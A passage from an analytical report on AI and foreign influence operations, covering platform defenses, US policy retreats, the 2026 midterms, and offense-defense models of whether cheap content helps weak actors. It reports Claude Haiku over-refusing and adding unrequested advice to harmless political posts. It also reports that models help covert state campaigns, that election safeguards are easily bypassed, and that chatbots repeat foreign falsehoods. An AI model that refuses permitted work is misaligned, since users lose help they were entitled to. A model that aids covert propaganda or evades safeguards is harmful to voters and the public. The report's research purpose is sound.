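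Refusals can also hinder people with a true story. Claude Haiku scored low partly because it was cautious about political posts in general, often adding unrequested advice about journalism to harmless ones. Three of the four Chinese models in the table, all but GLM 5.2, were more selective. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about harmless claims but only 18% of those about claims critical of China. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, blocked 55 of 200 such requests before the model could answer. A Uyghur exile group would get much less help from DeepSeek or Kimi than from GLM 5.2 or most Western models.

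The benchmark measures the models' willingness to help three states, so it cannot show whether they would refuse to help with a covert campaign for the United States, the United Arab Emirates or a ruling party in Africa. *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) separately tested six popular models and found that people could easily get around their election safeguards.

### What platforms see

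Platforms have the best view of the accounts themselves. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, lists platform signals that outsiders lack, such as internet addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. DiResta used to analyze influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory.

These signals matter more now that AI can reword a message endlessly. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer quoted in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), points out that people can keep making small changes to a post until some versions get past moderation. But a hundred accounts that share one phone look suspicious however original their posts are. Platforms that detect accounts by behavior also don't have to judge whether a political opinion is acceptable.

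A platform's own data is less useful for attribution. Login records might show that a network operates from China without showing who runs it or whether the government gave the orders. Outside researchers can sometimes fill this gap because they can follow an operation across several platforms, while each company sees only its own.

In August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Nitzberg (2026) reports in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* that 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta calls this X's first public takedown in years.

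The number of accounts is a poor guide to their influence. Platforms used to share removed posts with researchers often, and in October 2022 Twitter released the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted that year's midterm elections. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 84% got no likes. Without such data, outsiders can't tell whether the 200,000 accounts reached anyone.

### Less fact-checking, more notes

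In 2025 several platforms retreated from judging whether posts were true. In January, Meta said it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and replace it with community notes like those on X. TikTok began testing a similar feature, called Footnotes, alongside its fact-checkers. In September, YouTube said that people it had banned under old rules on Covid and election misinformation could apply to return.

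Volunteers write community notes, and a note becomes public only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. This requirement protects against a single faction taking over the system, but it also delays notes and may keep them from ever appearing on the most divisive subjects.

The companies kept removing covert networks. Google removed nearly 11,000 YouTube channels and other accounts in the second quarter of 2025, more than 7,700 of them linked to China. Meta removed 658 Facebook accounts in a network aimed at Romania in early 2025, and the nearly 2,700 Threads accounts that Taiwan had reported in November 2026. YouTube, by contrast, cited what the videos showed when it banned Explosive Media.

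Labels and provenance marks show how someone made a picture or video. The AI program can attach a signed record to the file, or hide a watermark in the image, a pattern that other software recognizes. OpenAI's plans for the 2026 midterms included watermarks, according to ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Launches Safeguards Against Election Misinformation for 2026 Midterms*. But a screenshot doesn't keep the attached record, and people who run their own models can switch the marks off.

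Provenance marks may help honest groups more than they hinder dishonest ones. A camera that signs its footage could help villagers prove that a clip of a massacre is real. But if courts and newsrooms come to expect a signature, people whose cheap phones can't sign footage will be less likely to be believed.

### The closed offices in Washington

Until 2025, four parts of the US government worked on foreign influence operations.

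| Office | Main work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Exposing foreign propaganda | Closed in December 2024, when its legal authority expired; its smaller successor closed in April 2025 |
| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | Investigating covert operations and warning companies | The attorney general disbanded it in February 2025 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helping state and local election officials | Put staff who had worked on disinformation on leave and ended funding for a center that shared warnings |
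| Foreign Malign Influence Center, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Combining what the intelligence agencies knew | The director announced in August 2025 that it would be dismantled |

These offices could learn things that no company could, because the government has spies, informants and subpoenas. US law enforcement provided the tip that led Facebook to the Internet Research Agency's later news site in 2020. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that federal cooperation with the states and with companies had weakened before the 2026 midterms.

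The US government continued to talk about the danger of foreign interference. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, President Trump warned in a televised address in July 2026 that foreigners could attack American election systems, and alleged that China had tried to influence the 2020 election.

### The free-speech objection

Critics of this work believe it became a way to censor Americans. The US Constitution bars the government from banning most political opinions, but officials could get a similar result by asking a platform to remove posts that express them. A company that fears new regulations may not feel free to refuse. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs who sued over such requests lacked standing, and it did not decide when a request becomes unlawful pressure.

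In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, published documents that she said proved the Global Engagement Center had taken part in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. The supposed proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of researchers that DiResta helped run. DiResta (2026), *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*, and the newsletter article about X's takedown dispute her claim. They report that the center sent the partnership 15 relevant tips, none with a request to censor anyone, and that 13 of the tips mentioned foreign state media. The researchers thought nine were worth passing to a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what the partnership sent them.

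DiResta is defending her own work, but given the numbers, it is hard to describe the center's part in 2020 as a censorship campaign. The numbers don't settle the broader objection, because the partnership also examined false claims by Americans, and a tip from a powerful government can feel like an instruction even if it is worded politely.

The objection is strongest when officials help decide that a citizen's sincere statement is false, and much weaker when a platform removes accounts that lie about who runs them, since any American can still express the same opinion. Rogers herself welcomed X's takedown of the Chinese accounts as a turn toward "counterspeech and exposure", and DiResta answered that Twitter and the Stanford researchers had been doing that for years. Strict limits on officials' contacts with platforms would have addressed most of the objection, and the offices that investigated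 foreign spies could have stayed open.

The retreat also removed a check on US influence operations. Between 2019 and 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations, one of which exposed covert accounts run by contractors linked to the Pentagon. The countries that such accounts target can rarely investigate them on their own.

### The 2026 midterms

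The elections of 3 November 2026 were the first national American vote after these closures. The Wesleyan Media Project, an American group that tracks political advertising, identified 220 ads made with AI and worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign. It called the new total "almost certainly" too low. The figures were reported by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which has a reason to make American elections look chaotic, but the count is the Wesleyan project's.

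That comes to more than $600,000 per ad. Generating a video costs almost nothing by comparison, so most of the money must have gone to showing the ads to voters. One ad showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America". A foreign troll could have made the same ad but, unlike American campaigns and their donors, could not have bought that much airtime.

Foreign operators looked for free ways to spread their content, and chatbots became one. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods. Companies that help to defend elections were thus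 spreading a foreign operation's story. It is unclear how many voters saw those answers. In a survey of voters that Xinhua cites, about two in five had received election information from an AI search summary, but only 1% considered AI their most credible source.

After the vote, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) concluded that neither had visibly changed the results, though experts worried about deeper divisions and lost trust. This is weak evidence that the remaining defenses worked, because foreign operations also had little measurable effect on votes in 2016, when the platforms barely defended themselves. Some operations in 2026 may also have gone unnoticed because fewer people were monitoring them.

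Influence operations may also have effects that don't show up in votes. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who measured how far stories from the Russian operation Storm-1516 changed what people talked about. They followed 11 invented stories about President Zelensky's supposed luxury purchases, spread over a year and a half. Each story contained a word that people had almost never used in posts about Zelensky, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers could count posts that contained both that word and his name without needing the full access to posts that X no longer offers cheaply.

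On average, a Storm-1516 story accounted for 8% of everything people on X wrote about Zelensky in the week after it appeared. Linvill said any marketing company would be proud of that share. But the count includes posts mocking or debunking the story, and the 11 stories measured were well documented, so they were probably more successful than most. Even so, Storm-1516 reached a large audience for years after researchers exposed it, and Linvill said it had released new stories only the week before the interview.

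### Europe, Moldova and Taiwan

The European Union has taken the opposite course from the United States and given its officials more power over platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine services that break these rules up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue. It opened a case against TikTok in December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in which a little-known candidate had surged on the platform.

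A year later the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the blue check marks X sells can mislead users about who is behind an account. Many of the pro-Iranian accounts that drew a billion views during the 2026 war had these check marks. The Commission also objected to the obstacles X had created for researchers.

The European Democracy Shield, which the Commission presented in November 2025, mostly coordinates and supports existing work. It includes a network of fact-checkers and a center where governments can share warnings, but adds few legal powers.

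Kallioniemi (2025), in *Beyond Defence*, a paper for an Estonian think tank, considers Western efforts like these too slow and too poorly funded. Authoritarian governments can launch a campaign without asking a parliament, move money into propaganda without public scrutiny, and keep foreign messages away from their own people, as Iran did with its wartime internet shutdown. Kallioniemi also writes that democracies are "losing the information war", but much of the evidence concerns how hard Russia and China are trying, which DiResta warns is not the same as how much impact they have.

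Moldova, with about 2.4 million people, has had to defend itself without the size or wealth that gets platforms to respond to a country's concerns. Lawfare describes a fake video in which Moldova's pro-Western president seemed to endorse a party friendly to Russia. The government set up a center against disinformation in 2023, suspended television channels that it accused of spreading Russian propaganda, and got help from the EU. Shortly before the September 2025 parliamentary election, the election commission excluded two pro-Russian parties over alleged illegal funding. The governing pro-European party won with just over half the vote.

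It is impossible to say how much these measures contributed to the result, because Moldovans abroad voted heavily for the winner and there was a war in neighboring Ukraine. The measures also show that the free-speech objection can be serious. A small state under attack may have good reasons to silence a channel or a party, but any government that wants to silence its opposition can give the same reasons.

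Taiwan relies more on volunteers. People who receive a suspicious message on LINE, the country's main messaging app, can forward it to a chatbot called Cofacts, which looks for a reply written by volunteers. This works even for private conversations that no platform or ministry can read. But Taiwan has advantages that most small states lack, including a rich economy, many programmers and an opponent whose language nearly everyone understands. Even with these advantages, it had to ask Meta to remove thousands of fake accounts before its 2026 elections.

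### Who is left out

Defenders focus on the languages they speak. Quelle and colleagues tested models only in English, and they warn that models probably comply more often in other languages, because safety features tend to be weaker in languages with little training data. Community notes need enough volunteers on different sides of an argument, which Kurdish or Somali users may not have. Islamic State supporters already seem to benefit from light moderation in Bengali.

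Poor countries have little power to change this. A country whose whole advertising market is worth a few million can only ask a company to act, whereas the European Commission can threaten it with a fine of billions. Help may also come late. The hoax about Stepan Bandera fooled schools in Lima for about two months, and OpenAI did not publish its report until October.

Weak movements also suffer when platforms' defenses affect the wrong people. In 2017, YouTube's software for finding extremist videos removed thousands of clips in which Syrians had documented their civil war. Software that detects corpses and armed men could not easily distinguish propaganda from evidence of a crime. Supporters of the Tanzanian government exploited platforms' removal rules by filing false copyright complaints against activists.

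Behavior can mislead platforms as much as content can. Activists in a dictatorship may share one phone, hide their location, use invented names and post at the same hour, all of which platforms associate with fake networks. A stricter platform would therefore catch more foreign operations but also remove more of these activists, who seldom know anyone at the company who could restore their accounts.

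## Does cheap content favor the attacker, and does that help the weak?

The argument that AI helps weak actors often runs in four steps:

1. AI makes it cheaper to attack people with propaganda.
2. Defense does not get cheaper as fast.
3. Attackers therefore gain.
4. Weak actors therefore gain.

It is doubtful that a tool that helps attackers also helps weak actors catch up, because strong actors run influence operations too. If it helps every attacker, it helps China against Taiwan as well as Iran against the United States. Weak actors close the gap only if they attack more relative to their size than strong actors do, or gain more from each attack.

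Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue for the earlier steps. They call AI neutral but argue that harmful uses are often easier to develop. One person can make a deepfake with ordinary tools, while defenders have to coordinate and keep adapting. They treat society as a whole as the defender, so they don't address which attackers gain most.

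### What a post costs

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) calculates how much propagandists could save by using a language model to write short social media posts. Job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations suggest that human writers earn $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produce 5 to 25 posts an hour, for an average of about $0.44 a post. A model could write one for $0.0006 to $0.024, roughly 18 to 730 times cheaper.

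The saving is smaller, though still large, if a person has to check the posts. The labor cost of each usable post is then:

hourly wage ÷ (posts a person can write per hour × speedup from reviewing × usable share of drafts)

For example, someone who can review a model's drafts four times as fast as they can write posts, and can use half of the drafts, produces twice as many posts an hour, which halves the labor cost of each post. Musser assumed that reviewing was 2 to 10 times as fast as writing. On average, a model saved money once at least a quarter of its drafts were usable. If three quarters were usable, an operation that published ten million posts would save about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. The $3 million is less than three months of the Internet Research Agency project's 2016 budget.

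Even a very reliable model cut the cost of a checked post by only about 70%, or roughly threefold. Models have become much cheaper to run since 2023, but this hardly changes the result because the reviewer's wages make up most of the remaining cost. Less checking would reduce the cost further. The commercial service that let Claude decide which posts its fake accounts should like or answer had already given the model some of a reviewer's work. An operator who publishes whatever the model writes could plausibly cut costs a hundredfold, but would risk publishing the model's leftover notes, as DCWeekly did.

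All these figures cover content alone. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing for it.

Musser's cost model also suggests that great powers gain little from building their own language models for propaganda. It compares adapting a free model for $600 with training a better one from scratch for $4.6 million. Training from scratch saved money only for campaigns of more than about 410 million posts. Chinese officials fabricate an estimated 448 million comments a year, but many separate offices write them, and none would save enough to justify training its own model.

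### Whether defense keeps up

An AI company can make attacks more expensive by catching operators and closing their accounts. Musser assumed that an operator loses between half an hour and two hours of work with each ban. If the only alternative were writing by hand, the company would need at least a 4% chance of catching the operator on each output to make its model not worth using. But an operator can switch to an open-weight model. If 70% of that model's drafts are usable, compared with 75% for the company's model, monitoring can add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign.

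Platforms are in a better position because they can look for shared devices and suspicious logins, which more polished writing does not hide. Some defensive work also takes less labor now. In the British persuasion study, an AI model rated the accuracy of far more claims than a team of fact-checkers could have. The claim that defense falls behind is therefore fairly convincing for defenses that judge text, but weaker for those that judge accounts.

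The debate about who benefits from new technology has gone on much longer in hacking, and it is still unsettled. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that hacking favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. He found that AI would strengthen some and weaken others, with no single answer overall.

### The offense-defense balance

The idea that technology can favor attackers comes from the study of war. The classic account is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbors feel less safe. The dilemma gets worse when attacking is easier than defending, because each state then has more reason to fear the others and to strike first.

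According to Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Jervis suggested measuring the balance either by comparing what the same spending achieves in attack and in defense, or by the advantage of moving first. Most later work compares spending. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a $1 million defense, the balance is 3 to 1.

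Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is nearly useless, because the attacker can walk around it. Spending twice as much completes the wall and makes it far more than twice as useful.

One of their models concerns software flaws. Suppose a program has ten hidden flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some of them at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the others. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have this many left to use:

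A × (10 − D) ÷ 10

When each side finds two of the ten flaws, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable ones. That number rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

They list four conditions that together produce this pattern:

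- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole achieves something if it gets through at one point, and almost nothing if it fails everywhere.

Missile defense probably does not meet the condition of covering every point. Interceptors miss, and large numbers of them would get in each other's way. In a simple model, doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the number that hit.

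Garfinkel and Dafoe did not apply this to influence operations, but posts seem more like missiles than software flaws, because a program has a limited number of flaws while an operator can always create another account or invent another story. If a platform removes 95% of fake posts, 50 out of 1,000 get through. If operators publish 100,000 and the platform expands enough to keep removing 95%, 5,000 get through. A defender can get closer to removing everything when the attacker is easy to recognize, as Twitter did with Islamic State's accounts by 2017.

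It is also hard to predict how a new technology will affect the balance between attack and defense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) note that before the First World War most analysts failed to see how strongly machine guns and barbed wire favored defense. They think the effects are easier to predict when both sides get more of something familiar than when they get something new. Cheap posts are more of something familiar, but a chatbot that argues with a voter for ten minutes is closer to something new, so experience from earlier operations may be a poor guide to its effects.

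### Opinions are not territory

Offense-defense theory fits influence operations badly. Opinions are harder to observe than control of a town, and two campaigns can both succeed with different people, while only one army can hold a town. An attacker may also want only to cause confusion, a goal with no equivalent in Glaser and Kaufmann's definition.

In a war, the defending state mostly pays for its own defense, but much of the defense against influence operations comes from companies with their own interests. Taiwan can report fake accounts on Threads, but Meta decides how many people work on removing them. A weak state may therefore be well protected on one platform and almost unprotected on another, whatever its government spends.

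An actor also attacks and defends at once, sometimes with the same message. When Iran's government published jokes about Trump, it was attacking American support for the war and defending its own reputation. A villager who films soldiers burning houses is defending the village by attacking the army's reputation. Counting the cost of such a video as spending on either attack or defense would be arbitrary.

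Garfinkel and Dafoe say that a balance between attack and defense exists only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. AI may well give an attacker the advantage in filling a hashtag with invented stories, yet do little to help one change an election result.

### Who attacks more

Smaller states were already publishing on a large scale before ChatGPT. Musser estimated the number of posts by each country's operators from the size of files that Twitter had released on removed campaigns, mostly from October 2018 to December 2021. Serbia and Saudi Arabia came first with about 17 million each, followed by Turkey with 15 million and Egypt with 7 million. Iran had 5.5 million, Russia 5 million, China 3.9 million and Cuba 2 million.

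These figures include only campaigns that Twitter found and chose to publish. They don't separate posts for foreigners from posts for a government's own citizens, and many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts were automated quotations from the Quran. Still, they suggest that a shortage of posts did not hold smaller states back. Groups without a government's payroll are more likely to have faced that shortage.

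Weak actors might also gain more from each attack because their opponents are more exposed. Lohn mentions the possibility that a small country could use hacking to threaten a more advanced country's many digital targets. Something similar may apply to propaganda. Americans use open platforms and can vote their leaders out, while Iran's government could shut off most of its people's internet access during the war. Americans were therefore easier to reach than Iranians, although both sides' attacks were cheap.

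But this advantage comes more from being closed than from being weak. China is strong and closed, so it can attack others while limiting what foreigners can tell its own people. Taiwan and Moldova are weak and open, and cheaper attacks leave them worse off unless their defenses also improve. The audiences with the poorest defenses are often in poor countries or use languages that platforms moderate lightly. An advantage for attackers could therefore harm many of the weak actors it is supposed to help.

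### Money, reorganization and small actors

Cheap tools tend to reach small actors. In a 2010 book, the political scientist Michael Horowitz explained why some military innovations spread more widely than others. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, an actor needs enough money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can change its recruiting, training and operations to use it. Costly innovations favor rich states. Innovations that require a major reorganization can favor smaller, more flexible actors, because large bureaucracies resist such changes.

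| Innovation | Money needed | Reorganization needed | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Widened the gap between major powers and other states |
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Most navies did not try to copy them |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Mainly to younger groups |

The entries on nuclear weapons and carriers follow a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*. The suicide bombing case comes from Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010). A suicide bombing costs little, but a group has to recruit and train people differently. Older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted the tactic. Al-Qaeda had little history of carrying out its own attacks and few habits to give up, so it sent people to learn from Hezbollah.

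Writing posts with a chatbot takes little money and little reorganization, so on this theory it should spread to almost everyone, including small actors and their opponents. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) expects military AI to spread quickly if it resembles commercial AI, which would leave the first users with little lasting advantage, but warns that expensive computing could help "the rich get richer". This looks less likely in propaganda, because small models write almost as persuasively as large ones.

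According to the theory, small actors gain most where a large organization has to change before it can use a tool well. Musser suggests that a propaganda department that gains status from having a large staff might not want software that replaces employees, while a hired firm would welcome the saving. In Iran, older officials resisted the humorous style that later worked well. But a great power with a slow bureaucracy can hire a faster firm, as Russia did with the Internet Research Agency's owner and China does with companies like GoLaxy.

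In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli dispute Horowitz's main example of a non-state innovation, suicide terrorism. They find that it does not support his theory once they correct problems in the research design. They argue that an explanation must also consider how much a group needs a way to overcome a technologically superior enemy. By that reasoning, weak actors should be especially eager to use AI. Yet armed groups have adopted it slowly and unevenly, perhaps because their followers distrust AI-made material.

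### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strong actor has a budget of 100 and a weak one has a budget of 1. The strong actor spends 40% of its budget on content, and the weak one spends 90%. The rest pays for getting the content to people, including accounts, advertising and technical equipment. At first, one unit of money buys either actor one unit of output, so their outputs are 100 and 1.

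The 40% figure is at least plausible for a large operation. Musser cites a 2014 report that about half of the Internet Research Agency's $10 million budget was for cash payments, probably salaries. The 90% figure describes a small group that pays people to write or make videos and has almost no money left to promote their work.

If content becomes k times cheaper and everything else costs the same, output grows by this factor:

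1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

Here, s is the share of the budget that originally went to content. When content becomes 100 times cheaper, the strong actor's output grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.004), or about 1.7. The weak actor's grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2.

| Assumption | Strong actor's output | Weak actor's output | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1 | 100 | 99 |
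| Content 100 times cheaper | 166 | 9.2 | 18 | 156 |
| Content 70% cheaper, as in Musser's model | 139 | 2.7 | 51 | 136 |
| Content free | 167 | 10 | 17 | 157 |
| 100 times cheaper, both spend 40% on content | 166 | 1.7 | 100 | 164 |
| 100 times cheaper, strong spends 90% and weak 40% | 917 | 1.7 | 554 | 916 |

In the basic case, the ratio between the strong actor and the weak one falls from 100 to 18, but the difference grows from 99 to 156. The ratio falls only because the weak actor had been spending a larger share of its budget on content, which became cheap. If both had spent the same share, the ratio would have stayed at 100.

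The last row may describe some real contests. A government with its own television channels pays little for distribution and a lot for staff, so it could save more than a movement that has volunteer writers but must pay for advertising. Saving the volunteers' time is also valuable, but it doesn't give the movement money for advertisements.

Making content even cheaper hardly helps. The weak actor's output can't grow more than tenfold, because a tenth of the original cost went to accounts and distribution. Once content is 100 times cheaper, these take up about 92% of the actor's budget, so a discount on advertising would help it much more than a better model.

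The strong actor could also spend more. To restore the old ratio of 100 to 1, it would need a budget of about 554, or five and a half times as much. Influence operations are a tiny part of a great power's spending. If an operation costs $15 million a year, the larger budget would be about $83 million, which a large state could easily pay if it thought the contest was important.

### When attention is fixed

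Output matters only if people see it, and more AI-made videos don't give people more time to watch. Suppose the same audience divides a fixed amount of attention between the two actors in proportion to their output. The weak actor's share then rises from 1% to about 5%, and the gap between the two shares shrinks from 98 percentage points to just under 90. With the 70% saving from Musser's model, the weak actor's share reaches only about 2%.

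Real audiences divide their attention unevenly. Most posts get almost none, while a few get a great deal. If nobody follows the weak actor and no platform recommends its posts, publishing nine times as many will still get it no attention. The basic example omits this problem because it assumes that the weak actor can buy more distribution at the old price. A movement that depends on organic engagement cannot do that, and one that platforms keep removing may not be able to buy distribution at any price.

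Popular material changes the result in the other direction. If each of the weak actor's posts attracts ten times as much attention as one of the strong actor's, the weak actor's share starts at 9% and rises to 36% when content becomes 100 times cheaper. This is closer to what happened with Explosive Media. Cheap content helps most when an actor already knows how to interest people.

AI also brings in competitors. Suppose 100 newcomers join the basic example, each with the same budget and spending habits as the weak actor, and the audience again divides its attention by output. The strong actor's share falls from 99% to 15%, and the newcomers together take 84%, but the original weak actor gets 0.8%, slightly less than it had before AI. About 82 newcomers are enough to cancel its gain from AI.

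Many weak actors can therefore take attention from a great power even though none of them gains much alone. Whether this helps any of them depends on what the others publish. A hundred groups that all want the same foreign army to leave would strengthen one another, but if their causes were unrelated, they would mostly compete with each other for attention.
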